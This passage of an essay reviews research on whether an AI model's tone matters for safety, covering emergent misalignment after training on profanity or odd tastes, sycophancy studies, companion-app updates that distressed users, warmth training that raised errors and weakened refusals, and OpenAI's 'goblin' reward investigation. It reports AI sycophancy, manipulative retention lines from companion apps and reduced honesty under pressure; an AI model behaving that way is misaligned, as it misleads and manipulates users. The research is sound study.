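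Fatigue from false alarms undermines the previous section's cost argument, which assumed that the chance of catching a fault stays fixed. In that section's example, testing stops being worthwhile if the share of harmful changes caught falls from a half to below a fifth. A team that has seen 19 false alarms for every real one could plausibly become that careless.

In a small experiment, swearing made a model's answers look more harmful than they were. For *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code*, a researcher fine-tuned a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, on about 2,000 encyclopaedia-style answers that a model had rewritten with frequent swearing but the same facts. Other models then scored the fine-tuned model's answers to unrelated questions for harm. One judge gave a vulgar but harmless description of the Svalbard seed vault only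 10 out of 100. The researcher switched judges and told the new one to ignore profanity, which reduced the bias but didn't remove it. Of the 75 answers that scored worst, the researcher considered only 10 clearly malicious. Most of the rest were rude, odd or incoherent.

Those 10 answers also count against the cosmetic view. A comparison model fine-tuned on the polite originals gave no malicious answers, so training on a coarser voice with the facts held constant seems to have caused some malicious answers. The researcher thought nearly everything the model trained on the coarser voice wrote suited a person who swears a lot, which fits the persona account of Marks and colleagues. This was one small model, and one person made most of the judgements, with relatives checking a few. There were probably many false alarms and a few real ones.

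Developers can reduce alarm fatigue by having a change of tone trigger automated tests first and involving people only if a score moves. They can also watch for specific changes of tone, such as swearing. TechSpot's *Newer AI models are swearing more, and it usually means they're failing* (2026) describes a study by the analyst firm Vals of 102 models, 88 of which never swore. The others swore almost entirely in the reasoning they wrote before their final answers. Attempts at a task that contained swearing succeeded 12% of the time, compared with 39% of all attempts. Swearing in a model's reasoning is therefore a useful sign that the model is stuck, but a monitor that treated it as evidence of bad values would usually be wrong.

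### Who gets to choose the voice

Even if monitors were perfectly accurate, treating an unusual voice as a hazard would be objectionable in principle, because it overrides people's legitimate reasons for wanting different voices from an assistant. Barlow preferred the swearing ChatGPT. An Australian user told Business Insider that it made conversations feel more natural. OpenAI places as many of its instructions as it can at the guideline level, partly to avoid being paternalistic. It also gives businesses wide latitude, reasoning that those with overly restrictive products will lose customers.

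Some safety researchers treat voice as a hazard. *SweEval* (Patel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) is a safety benchmark for business use that tests whether models will swear when instructed to. The realistic pirate would do badly on it, though his swearing is correct behaviour under the Model Spec. A bank has good reason to want a model that never swears at customers, but that reason is its reputation and its customers' expectations, which don't make the pirate unsafe.

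Strict rules about voice may also affect some groups more than others. The researcher who ran the profanity experiment plans to repeat it with African American Vernacular English and with autistic speech patterns. If automated judges give those lower scores, as they did with swearing, a monitor for "off" tone would penalise businesses for making an assistant sound like some of its users. This is still a hypothesis, but it is a good reason to check a tone monitor for this bias before relying on it.

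Users can be strongly attached to an assistant's voice. Lambert recounts in *An Introduction to Character Training* that when OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, users protested so intensely that the company restored it for paying users within about a day. But GPT-4o's sycophancy had caused serious trouble that spring. A user who asked for it back may have wanted its warmth, its readiness to agree, or both, and a right to choose a warm voice doesn't settle whether a company should also provide a model that agrees so readily.

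The argument from choice is much stronger for a voice the user chose than for one that arrived in an update. If a user asks ChatGPT to roast them, OpenAI wants the model to do it, even though its defaults rule out abuse. The people GPT-5.2 Instant told to calm down hadn't asked for that. The model responded as though they were distressed, so their complaint was about more than word choice. Respect for users' choices gives them grounds to object to an unwanted voice, and gives developers a reason to announce such changes and let people decline them. OpenAI kept GPT-5.2 Instant available for three months after replacing it, but only for paying users.

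## The view that tone can harm users even if values stay the same

On the direct-harm view, tone can matter for safety because it affects people directly, whatever it indicates about the model. When GPT-5.2 Instant told calm people to take a breath, they disliked being spoken to that way, and they would have disliked it even if every test had shown that the model was honest and careful.

The direct-harm view holds that a change in tone can itself harm users, whereas the warning view treats it as a sign that the model's values have changed. A deliberate change of tone is rarely such a sign, but it can hurt users as much as an accidental one. Good results on tests of the model's values also don't show how a new tone affects a lonely user.

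A particular tone might harm users for as long as they use the assistant, or an abrupt change in tone might distress those who were attached to the old one. These two possible harms need separate evidence, partly because they can call for opposite remedies. If a developer replaces a harmful tone quickly, this shortens users' exposure to it, but the sudden change might distress those attached to it.

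### The effect of a given tone

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Science, 2026) measured how often 11 AI models endorsed what users had done or planned to do. They used 3,027 general requests for advice, 2,000 Reddit posts by people whom other Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute, and 6,560 statements describing potentially harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature. On average, the models affirmed users 49% more often than people did. They sided with the Reddit posters in 51% of cases and endorsed 47% of the potentially harmful actions.

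The 49% is probably a difference in percentage points, because the human endorsement rate for the Reddit disputes was zero by design and a relative increase from zero is undefined. On general advice, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models apparently did so about 87% of the time. The rates for general advice and harmful actions also exclude answers that took no explicit position, which were most of a typical model's answers.

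The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute and read an AI answer that either took their side or told them they were wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. The table shows how sycophantic answers changed participants' average ratings compared with critical ones.

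| Experiment | Belief in being right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with warm or neutral tone | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined dispute, with the answer attributed to a person or an AI | +43% | −21% |
| Real dispute, in live chat | +25% | −10% |

When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read critical answers apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read sycophantic ones. Participants still trusted the sycophantic AI more and were more inclined to use it again. The study had no neutral comparison group, so some of the difference may exist because the critical answers made people more contrite.

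The first experiment in the table also tested tone separately. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) describe having GPT-4o rewrite each answer in the voice of a close friend without changing the content. The friendlier voice made no significant difference to how right participants felt or how willing they were to make amends. Sycophantic answers don't need a warm tone to be persuasive. Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) gives the example of a user who had deceived a girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed. The model answered in almost academic language that the user's actions, "while unconventional", seemed to come from a genuine desire to understand the relationship.

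By the definitions used here, the harm in these experiments came from the model's values. The study is strong evidence that sycophancy affects people's judgment, but it counts slightly against the idea that tone does so independently.

The tone experiment leaves open whether tone has effects that take longer to develop. Participants read one answer about an imagined dispute, but reliance on a chatbot presumably builds up over weeks. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* makes a similar point about the whole study, which covered only brief interactions.

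There is some evidence that a caring manner affects how people feel. In the Harvard Gazette's *When lonely hearts turn to AI* (2026), Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School describes experiments in which people felt less lonely after talking to a caring, friendly chatbot. The loneliest benefited most. The relief recurred each day for a week but didn't carry over to the next day. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) adds that the caring chatbot relieved loneliness more than a task-based assistant did, mainly because people felt heard. The two kinds of chatbot differ in more than tone, but tone is probably part of the explanation.

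Greg Epstein, a humanist chaplain at Harvard and MIT, thinks the same findings suggest that the technology is addictive, because relief that wears off overnight brings the user back. But the comfort of a phone call with a friend can wear off overnight too. It matters more whether people who find comfort in a chatbot spend less time with other people. De Freitas notes that the strongest studies of this, a four-week trial and a 12-month survey, had no comparison group that went without AI. In *Tool or Companion?*, Maurich Novelli, Shergill and Teixeira (2026) argue that designed warmth encourages people to treat a chatbot as a social being, which may be especially risky for vulnerable users. Their argument is plausible, but it doesn't establish how often warmth leads to harm.

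Some companion apps exploit an emotional manner more directly. De Freitas cites an audit of five such apps, all of which used manipulative replies when users tried to leave, such as "I exist solely for you, remember?" These replies increased engagement. The emotional manner helps them work, but a chatbot that guilt-trips a user into staying also puts engagement ahead of what the user wants, so its values are at fault too. The same is true of a model that makes larger errors when users are sad, which a later section discusses.

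### The effect of an abrupt change

In February 2023, the companion app Replika removed erotic roleplay without warning, after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about risks to minors. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which many users found colder. De Freitas and colleagues treated these updates as natural experiments and analysed 54,861 Reddit posts from Replika and ChatGPT forums, written in the 30 days before and after each update. A language model classified the posts, and two of the researchers checked 350 of them by hand.

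*Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports that the share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% for Replika and from 20% to 33% for ChatGPT. Replika users' negativity was elevated on 29 of the next 30 days, according to Infobae's *Por qué las actualizaciones de chatbots emocionales pueden tener impacto* (2026). Among posts that expressed the loss of an attachment, about 20% on the Replika forum and 15% on the ChatGPT forum also mentioned mental health, in terms such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

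These percentages are shares of posts, and the people who wrote the posts are not typical users. People who join a chatbot's forum are probably more attached to it than most users are, and someone who is upset may post several times while contented users post nothing. De Freitas expects the average user to react less strongly. The researchers also measured language and didn't assess anyone clinically.

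Much of the negativity could have been ordinary annoyance, so the team also asked Replika users how they would feel about losing their companion and other things, such as a favourite app, a car or a pet. Users didn't expect to be noticeably more disappointed by losing the companion than by losing other technologies, but they expected to mourn it more than anything else in the survey except a pet. De Freitas concludes that these bonds are attachments in the psychological sense. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies that found insufficient evidence of true attachment or behavioural addiction. Distress can be serious without fitting either category, so the dispute matters less for developers than for psychologists.

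Neither update changed only tone. Replika lost a feature, and GPT-5 was a different, less sycophantic model. Users were also upset about how OpenAI made the change. The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now "significant social events"* describes an analysis of 1,482 posts protesting GPT-4o's removal. About 27% showed emotional attachment, but the researcher identified the lack of choice as the main reason for the protest.

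GPT-5's reduced sycophancy was an improvement in the model's values, but some users were distressed anyway. This is still a problem for the view that tone matters only as a sign of a model's values.

In *Disrupted Companionship*, Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026) studied a wider range of events. They compiled 30 changes that disrupted people's relationships with AI companions and analysed Reddit discussions around 19 of them. After an average disruption, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by about 10%, and the odds that it expressed suicidal thoughts by about 11%. The rise in suicidal expression was much larger when the change took away something that sustained the relationship, such as access to a particular model, and their estimates seem to imply little or no rise when it didn't.

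Most changes of tone probably belong in the milder group. Four of the 30 events were changes to the model behind a companion that users could still reach, including the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025. Do and colleagues judged that three of these four left the means of sustaining the relationship intact. Their sample probably overstates the effect of a typical update, because they included events in which users kept some access only if there were documented complaints. *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026) suggests that users' reactions may depend on whether they believe the original companion is still there. If so, a large change of voice could be harmless in one product and painful in another.

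### Notice, gradual change and tests with users

If abrupt changes of tone can hurt people, developers have reason to announce changes, introduce them gradually and test them with vulnerable users, though the evidence for these measures is uneven.

Do and colleagues cite an experiment in which people felt less loss if they were warned before an immersive AI interaction ended, especially if they were strongly attached. In their own data, poor notice didn't make the immediate reaction worse, but expressions of depression grew faster afterwards. Practical help was more clearly associated with how people reacted. When companies offered no such help, for example continued access to the old model or a way to export conversations, the immediate rise in expressions of loneliness was considerably larger. OpenAI had advertised GPT-5 in advance, but notice is of limited use to people who can't keep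 the model they prefer. *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026) describes users who set behavioural instructions to keep their companion stable when updates disrupt it.

The case for gradual change rests mostly on common sense. De Freitas recommends that designers avoid abrupt updates, but none of these studies compared a sudden change with a slow one. Gradual change would be a mistake when the old voice comes with a dangerous fault. If OpenAI had phased out GPT-4o's flattery over several weeks in April 2025, the model would have praised more users for stopping their medication, as it had already praised one. This conflict may be common, because half of the disruptions that Do and colleagues compiled had a safety or regulatory motive. The best solution, where possible, is to correct the conduct immediately and keep the familiar voice. Whether developers can do that depends on how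 closely the model's style is coupled to its values.

The case for testing with vulnerable users is stronger than the available data might suggest. Do and colleagues found no reliable sign that disruptions affecting vulnerable groups had worse effects, but only nine of their 30 events directly affected such groups, so they could easily have missed a difference. In De Freitas's experiments, lonely people benefited most from a caring chatbot, and they would plausibly be hurt most if it turned cold. In WUWM's *Should chatbots remind you that they're not real?* (2026), the public health researcher Linnea Laestadius describes Replika users who felt suicidal after their chatbot behaved out of character. Some US states want chatbots to remind users periodically that they aren't human, and Laestadius worries that these reminders could cause similar distress. Safety measures that interrupt a persona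 therefore need testing too.

A developer could run such tests by giving consenting volunteers the new voice for several weeks, with clinical support available, and measuring their mood, reliance on the assistant and contact with other people. Simulated conversations with distressed users, covered in a later section, could catch some problems before volunteers take part.

Harm from a change in tone doesn't give a developer a reason to search for hidden misalignment. If users grieve for an earlier, warmer ChatGPT, their grief is evidence of how the change affects people, but it isn't evidence that the new model is more likely to be deceptive. Testing the model's refusals or studying its internal activity wouldn't help those users.

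### Whether this is AI safety

A sceptic could accept these findings and still call them a matter of product quality or consumer protection. People also mourn when a television series ends, but preventing that isn't considered a safety team's job. Notice and continued access are ordinary consumer remedies, and existing law already applies to some of these companies. Italy fined Replika's parent company €5 million in 2025. Handling complaints about a cold tone would also leave safety teams less time for risks such as bioweapons and deception.

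Dan Jurafsky, the senior author of the Science study, rejects this division for sycophancy, which he calls "a safety issue" that needs regulation and oversight. Cheng and colleagues call sycophancy a distinct and currently unregulated category of harm and suggest that regulators could require audits of models' behaviour before release. But their argument is about models that endorse bad conduct, and it doesn't automatically extend to tone, because a friendlier voice had no significant effect on participants' judgments.

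A better reply about tone is that safety in most industries includes unintended injuries. Regulators test medicines for side effects, for example. If an assistant's tone made vulnerable users more likely to harm themselves, it would be strange to call that a quality problem just because the model's values were sound. Consumer law also tends to be enforced after people have complained, while a developer's launch review can prevent the harm. OpenAI has partly accepted this reasoning, since it already includes emotional reliance in its safety tests.

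The sceptic is right that most complaints about tone don't belong in that review. The severity of the harm is a sensible dividing line. A product team can deal with a voice that irritates users, but evidence that a voice increases self-harm or serious dependence should go to the people who can stop a release, even if nothing suggests that the model's values have changed.

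## Does training for tone change accuracy, agreement and refusals?

Several researchers have measured how much changing a model's style also changes its values. They trained models on answers meant to differ only in tone, or something close to it, and then tested the models' behavior. Most studied warmth, and they disagree about whether warmth itself caused the damage they measured.

### The warmth experiment

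Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, started from 1,617 real conversations that ChatGPT users had shared publicly. These covered factual, technical, creative and advice questions, and included refusals so that the models would not lose the ability to refuse. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite all 3,667 answers in a warmer voice while preserving the exact meaning and factual accuracy, and compared 50 of the rewrites with the originals. They then fine-tuned five models (Llama 8B, Llama 70B, Mistral Small, Qwen 32B and GPT-4o) on the warm answers.

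The original and warm models then answered questions from four sets in free text. Three sets of 500 questions each covered general knowledge, common misconceptions and medicine, and a fourth set of 125 covered conspiracy theories and other disinformation. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35% across the sets. The warm models made more errors on all four, by 8.6 percentage points on medicine, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on general knowledge. The Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the same title (2026) gives the example of a question about whether coughing prevents a heart attack. Most models correctly reject the idea, but a warm model might answer that it's "fascinating how it can sometimes provide relief!"

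The researchers also added a sentence or two to each question, in which the user expressed a feeling, described their relationship with the model, mentioned the stakes or stated a wrong answer as their own belief. The table shows how many more errors the warm models made than the originals in some of these conditions.

| What the user added to the question | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
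|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.43 |
| Admiration for the model, or deference to it | 5.24 |
| High or low stakes | 7.42 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A wrong belief | 11 |
| A wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Anger, happiness and closeness made no significant difference to the gap.

The 11-point figure includes both sycophancy and a general loss of accuracy. The warm models made 6.8 points more errors even when the user expressed neither a belief nor an emotion, so only about four of the 11 points reflect a greater readiness to agree.

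In their abstract, Ibrahim and colleagues report that errors increased by 10 to 30 points, which is hard to reconcile with the average increase of 7.43 points across five models and four question sets, for questions with nothing added. Even the largest average in the table is only 12.1, so the range can't describe the typical effect. It most likely describes the worst combinations of model, question set and user message, although the main text doesn't explain how the researchers arrived at it. Relative figures also make the effect look larger. Because the original models made few errors on some question sets, an average increase of about 7 points amounts to 60% more errors. For most purposes, 7 points is the fairest summary, or about 12 when the user is sad or mistaken.

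### What the controls rule out

Fine-tuning can damage a model in ways that have nothing to do with tone, so Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations.

The warm models scored about as well as the originals on standard tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, except that Llama 8B lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often as before. The larger models had therefore probably not become worse at everything. A developer who ran only these standard tests would probably have approved the warm models.

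Answer length accounted for little of the effect. The warm answers were shorter, averaging 734 characters compared with 877, and shorter answers tended to contain more errors. But adjusting for length reduced the effect from 7.43 points to 6.99.

The most important control tested whether any fine-tuning on these conversations would have had the same result. The researchers trained "cold" versions of Qwen 32B, Llama 70B and GPT-4o on the same conversations, with the answers rewritten to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points above the original models' to 13 points below. They were consistently lower than the warm models' rates, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of conditions. The comparison is slightly unfair for GPT-4o, because its cold version was unstable in training and needed a lower learning rate,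 which makes each update to the weights smaller. The researchers used identical settings for the warm and cold versions of Qwen and Llama.

Finally, the researchers used a system prompt to ask the same three models for warmth, without retraining them. Accuracy fell again, but the effects were smaller and varied more between models and question sets. The largest drops were 14 points for Qwen and 12 for Llama 70B, both when users stated wrong beliefs. Some of the link between warmth and error must therefore exist before anyone fine-tunes the model.

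These controls may not separate the effect of friendly wording from that of validation. The researchers' definition of warmth included validating language, along with empathy, informality and inclusive pronouns such as "we". Validating a view is close to agreeing with it, so training on answers that call users' views understandable may teach a model to avoid contradicting people, even if the facts in those answers are unchanged. A check of 50 rewrites could easily miss small shifts toward agreement. The experiment is therefore good evidence about warmth as companies usually understand it, but weaker evidence about friendly wording without validation.

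### Why both sides can cite it

This experiment offers evidence for both views of tone. In support of the warning view, a change meant to affect only tone made five models less accurate, and standard tests mostly missed the problem. Defenders of the cosmetic view can reply that refusals and general ability barely changed, and that the cold models did at least as well as the originals.

Those who consider tone drift safety-relevant tend to overlook the direction of the change. A model that has become warmer is more likely to have become less accurate, but one that has become colder is not, so knowing only that a model's tone has changed isn't very informative. Those who disagree tend to overlook that companies have strong reasons to move in the riskier direction and make their models warmer, as OpenAI had after users found GPT-5 cold.

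The experiment provides less support for the direct-harm view, because the warm models gave sad users more false answers as well as a different tone.

### Warmth, or simply more training?

Ibrahim and colleagues compared warm training with cold training, but they didn't train any model on the same conversations with the original answers. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) included this comparison in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They assembled a larger set of 15,870 conversations from the same public collection and trained three models, each with about 8 billion weights, from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. They kept the original answers in one version of the data, rewrote them all warmly in another, and matched the tone to the subject in a third.

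On the three question sets that both teams used (general knowledge, misconceptions and medicine), scores fell by an average of about 6 points whether the models were trained on the original answers or the warm rewrites. In mathematics, Llama's score fell 14 points after training on the original answers but rose 2 after training on the warm rewrites. Shi and colleagues conclude that the main cause of the declines was a mismatch between the long, casual conversations in the training data and the short factual questions in the tests.

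This seriously challenges the earlier result but doesn't overturn it. The two teams ran their most informative controls on models of different sizes. The Oxford team trained cold versions of only its three largest models, while Shi and colleagues trained only small models. The smallest Oxford model was also the only one to lose general knowledge. Perhaps small models get worse after almost any further training, while larger ones get worse specifically after training for warmth. If so, both teams could be right about the models they tested.

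The tests also differed. Shi and colleagues tested misconceptions and medicine with multiple-choice questions, where a warm manner has little opportunity to affect the answer. Their sycophancy test could show almost no decline in resistance to the user's view, because the models resisted only about 4% to 6% of the time before any training.

Their next experiment does support a link between warmth and lower honesty. They built a smaller set of 4,803 examples on the same subjects as the tests, and had GPT-4o answer the same prompts either warmly throughout or in a tone suited to each subject. Training on the warm answers now barely affected scores on general knowledge, misconceptions or medicine. But it lowered scores on MASK, which tests whether a model under pressure contradicts the beliefs it states otherwise. The honesty score fell by 23 points for Llama, 9 for Qwen and 13 for DeepSeek.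 After training on the answers with a suited tone, it fell by 8 for Llama and 6 for DeepSeek, and rose by 20 for Qwen. GPT-4o wrote each set of answers separately, so they may differ in content as well as tone. Still, the results suggest that warmth affects a model's honesty under pressure more than its knowledge, which would fit the larger gaps in the Oxford study when users were sad or mistaken.

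The finding about sadness is less secure. When Shi and colleagues added sad, angry, happy or desperate remarks to their questions, honesty scores rose for all six model versions they tested, while medical reasoning fell for five. One untrained Llama model sometimes directed people to crisis services instead of answering their medical question. A user's emotion evidently changes a model's answers, but it doesn't always make the model more likely to agree.

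In a preliminary run, the team also used reinforcement learning to reward one model for empathy. The model became more empathetic, but its factual recall and honesty fell. A single run on one small model is weak evidence, but its method is closer than that of the fine-tuning experiments to how companies use reward signals to shape personality.

The models in these training experiments are small or old by late 2026 standards. *FIGS* (2026) tests eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, but changes only their system prompts. With an ordinary prompt, the models were often sycophantic but rarely cold. A prompt that told them to prioritise accuracy made all eight less sycophantic, but seven then more often failed to validate users when they should have. About half of these new failures were severe. On a smaller set of scenarios, the problem persisted in two of four models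 even when the prompt explicitly allowed warmth. So agreement and manner still change together in current models, at least when a developer tries to change one of them with a general instruction.

### Three different results on refusals

The warm models in the Oxford study refused harmful requests as often as the originals. Two other studies, both on small open models, found that training for warmth or empathy did affect refusals, but one found an increase and the other a decrease.

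Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026), in *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, used existing collections of paired answers in which a person or a model had marked one answer as better. They had a language model label the values each answer expressed. For each of 15 values, including empathy, humour, honesty and deception, they then trained eight open models to favour whichever answer expressed it. They also asked for the value in a system prompt.

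Training for empathy, honesty or respect for the law made the models refuse harmful requests more often. Training for deception, violence or creativity made them refuse less often, and creativity had the largest effect of the three. All 15 values made the models sound more empathetic and validating. Scores in mathematics and general knowledge hardly changed.

The amount of training may explain why creativity training affected refusals more than violence training did. The researchers had 30,779 pairs for creativity, 1,780 for deception and 637 for violence. Models trained on violence expressed it in under 4% of their answers to political writing prompts, so the smaller effect on refusals isn't surprising.

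The universal rise in validation might also come from the training data as a whole rather than from the 15 values. Arora and colleagues compared their models with untrained ones, not with models trained on a random selection of the same pairs. If the pairs generally favour validating answers, training on any large subset could make a model more validating. That would still matter to developers, who routinely use such collections.

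This study is also weaker evidence about tone than the warmth experiment, because the paired answers differed in content. Humour comes closest to pure tone, but training for it still affected what a Mistral model asserted, including claims about having a physical body. The empathy labels are doubtful, since human annotators agreed that an answer expressed empathy in only 38% of the cases they checked.

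Cheung and Yang (2026) found in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* that training on ordinary empathetic data could greatly weaken refusals. After training on EmpatheticDialogues, a widely used set of supportive conversations, a small Qwen model complied with 75% of harmful requests, up from 40%. Compliance also rose in two of the other three models. When they instead followed the Oxford procedure and trained on ChatGPT answers rewritten to be warmer, compliance rose in two of the four models.

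They probably got a different result from the Oxford team because they trained their models harder. Their learning rate was 20 times the Oxford team's rate for its open models, and they trained for up to five passes through the data, compared with the Oxford team's two. Their models were also smaller, and they used a different set of harmful requests. They counted an answer as compliant if it contained none of about 30 standard refusal phrases, so a warm model that declined in its own words could count as having complied.

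Cheung and Yang's remedy also helps explain the cause. They rewrote the conversations so that the users had what psychologists call "low agreeableness", a tendency to be sceptical, blunt and resistant to social pressure, while the assistant stayed warm and tried to calm things down. The four models trained on these conversations complied with fewer harmful requests than the originals and sounded warmer. When the researchers rewrote only the users' side, refusals improved but the added warmth largely disappeared.

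This makes sense if models learn from what usually accompanies warmth. A warm assistant rarely has to say no in friendly conversations, so training on them pairs warmth almost entirely with compliance. Conversations with difficult users give the assistant chances to be kind without giving in. The effect is more interesting than that of ordinary refusal training because the training conversations contained no harmful requests or explicit safety labels.

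The evidence is only moderately strong. The researchers chose low agreeableness because it did best among ten personality datasets in a pilot, then reused the pilot's model and test in the main experiments. Compared with plain warm training on the same source conversations, the reduction in compliance was statistically significant for only one of four models after correction for multiple comparisons. The researchers also looked for an internal cause by measuring the overlap between activity patterns associated with warmth and compliance. Plain warm training reduced this overlap too, even though it weakened some models' refusals, so the measurement doesn't explain much.

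Formatting can also affect refusals. In *When Style Breaks Safety*, Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small Llama model on harmless answers in a particular format. The model became more likely to comply with harmful requests in that format, and the effect grew with the share of training examples that used it. Adding a small amount of safety training in the same format preserved refusals in three models. The researchers suspect that the fine-tuning teaches models to associate a format with harmless intentions. This fault is narrower than a change of character, but a test that used only plainly formatted requests would miss it.

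### Harmless answers that are merely odd

Training on harmful content can change a model's character, as the insecure-code experiment showed. OpenAI found the same effect in models trained to answer incorrectly in any of several narrow subjects, but not in models trained to answer correctly. A few researchers have asked whether training a model to write in an odd manner can also change its character, even when the content is neither harmful nor incorrect.

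The main experiment on tone comes from *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code*, which trained a model on factual answers rewritten to be full of swearing. The model gave a few malicious replies. Two other models had screened the rewritten answers and rejected any that were hostile to the reader or insulting about particular groups, so it is less likely that the model copied the malice from its training text. The malicious replies resembled those of an unpleasant person, whereas models trained on insecure code can sound like cartoon villains.

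A simpler explanation than a change of character is that hostile text may be more likely to follow a swear word, whichever model is writing. The researcher proposed testing this by having the original model continue answers from the first swear word. If its continuations were equally hostile, training would have taught the model to swear, and the swearing would have led to the hostility. A developer could then remove most of the hostility by removing the swearing.

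Woodruff (2025), in *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4.1 on answers that expressed unpopular tastes in areas such as music and architecture. The model then gave misaligned answers to questions from the insecure-code study 15.9% of the time. Training GPT-4.1 on insecure code had a much larger effect. Popular tastes, expressed just as strongly, had a notably smaller effect than unpopular ones. Unpopular tastes still caused misalignment when the answers expressed them mildly and explained them at length. The results also held for a Qwen model.

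A preference for ugly buildings is an opinion, so this experiment isn't strictly about tone, but it is relevant because the opinions were harmless. One reader objected that the model might have learned to give unpopular answers, some of which a judge would mark as evil. Another suggested that the training implied an edgy character who says things to provoke a reaction, and proposed repeating the experiment with the same tastes expressed sheepishly. If the model then behaved well, the cause would be how the tastes were expressed.

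*Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?*, a partly satirical 2025 post by Bostock, describes training a small OpenAI model to answer ordinary questions with harmless remarks about excrement. The model then gave more harmful answers than a comparison model trained on normal answers to the same questions. The excrement answers were far less probable than the normal ones under the original model, so training had to change it more. Perhaps any large push away from normal answers has some effect. But another reader rewrote the excrement answers in mystical language, which made them slightly less probable still, and found less misalignment.

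*Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons for caution about all of these numbers. The researchers repeated the aesthetic and excrement experiments on a small Llama model and found misalignment in 5.88% and 4.52% of coherent answers. They treat these figures as a baseline for the effect of harmless but unusual training, which other studies should subtract before claiming a more specific cause. They also rescored the same answers with different judges and cut-offs, and the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. A result near 5% could therefore change substantially with a different judge or cut-off.

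*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) adds that models with the same overall score can misbehave in different ways, and that a loss of competence can look like misalignment. The second point is a particular concern for the swearing model, which also became less coherent. Woodruff's 15.9% is harder to dismiss because the comparison with popular tastes used the same kind of training and the same questions.

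### Which tones carry values with them

The evidence is strongest for warmth. In several model families, training for warmth has made models less accurate and more likely to agree with users, and system prompts have had weaker effects in the same direction. Researchers still dispute how much of the accuracy loss comes from warmth and how much from further training, especially for small models. The effect on refusals depends so heavily on the data and the intensity of training that it can't be assumed in advance.

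A colder tone has not reduced accuracy in the models tested, but it could still do harm in other ways. The recent models that became less sycophantic under an accuracy prompt also failed to support users who deserved it, and the Oxford team didn't report whether its cold models refused harmful requests as often as before.

The evidence suggests that training for swearing or odd tastes shifts a model's values slightly, but it is unclear how much of this comes from the judge, the unusual data or the manner itself. Formatting has been shown to affect refusals, mainly for requests in the same format. None of these experiments isolated formality, dry humour, answer length or emoji, so most of the changes OpenAI announced in 2026, such as fewer bullet points and teaser phrases, have still not been tested for effects on values. It is reasonable to expect little effect from them, but no experiment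 has shown this.

Even for warmth, the link seems to depend on the training examples. Developers can train a warm assistant on conversations in which it disagrees kindly, corrects mistakes and declines requests. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest using skilled therapists' responses. The low-agreeableness data offers some evidence that this approach can protect refusals, and matching tone to subject seems to help with honesty. Nobody has yet shown that either method preserves accuracy in a large model when a user is both sad and wrong.

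## Does a trained personality stay where it was meant to apply?

Offering a tone only as an optional setting may not limit its side effects to the users who choose it. If the developer trains the model to perform that tone well, the new weights can affect everyone else's answers too. In April 2026, OpenAI published a detailed account of a trained habit that spread well beyond its setting.

### The goblin investigation

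OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) is about Nerdy, a former option in ChatGPT's personality menu. Its system prompt instructed the model to be an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" and to undercut pretension with playful language. OpenAI also trained its models with a reward for the Nerdy style, which it applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present.

The first clear sign of trouble came after GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025. Users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI examined its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for them to be included. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. The words mostly appeared in metaphors. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman's ChatGPT Couldn't Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) lists examples that users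 reported, including that ovens "are filthy little goblins". At the time, OpenAI didn't find the numbers especially alarming.

The words increased more with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI looked at where they occurred. They were especially common in answers to users who had selected the Nerdy personality. Staff then used Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to compare answers the model had written to the same task during reinforcement learning, checking how the reward signals scored those with "goblin" or "gremlin" and those without. The Nerdy reward stood out immediately because it tended to score answers with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

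This comparison is better evidence than the figures from ChatGPT's users. People who choose a nerdy voice may also ask more questions about fantasy games, which would lead to more mentions of goblins even if the reward had no effect. Comparing answers to the same task rules out that explanation.

The reward explained the goblins in Nerdy answers but not those elsewhere, so OpenAI tracked how often the words appeared during training with and without the Nerdy prompt. As mentions increased in answers with the prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without it.

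OpenAI thinks a feedback loop helped the habit spread:

1. The reward favours playful answers.
2. Some of those answers contain creature metaphors.
3. The model therefore produces more creature metaphors in training.
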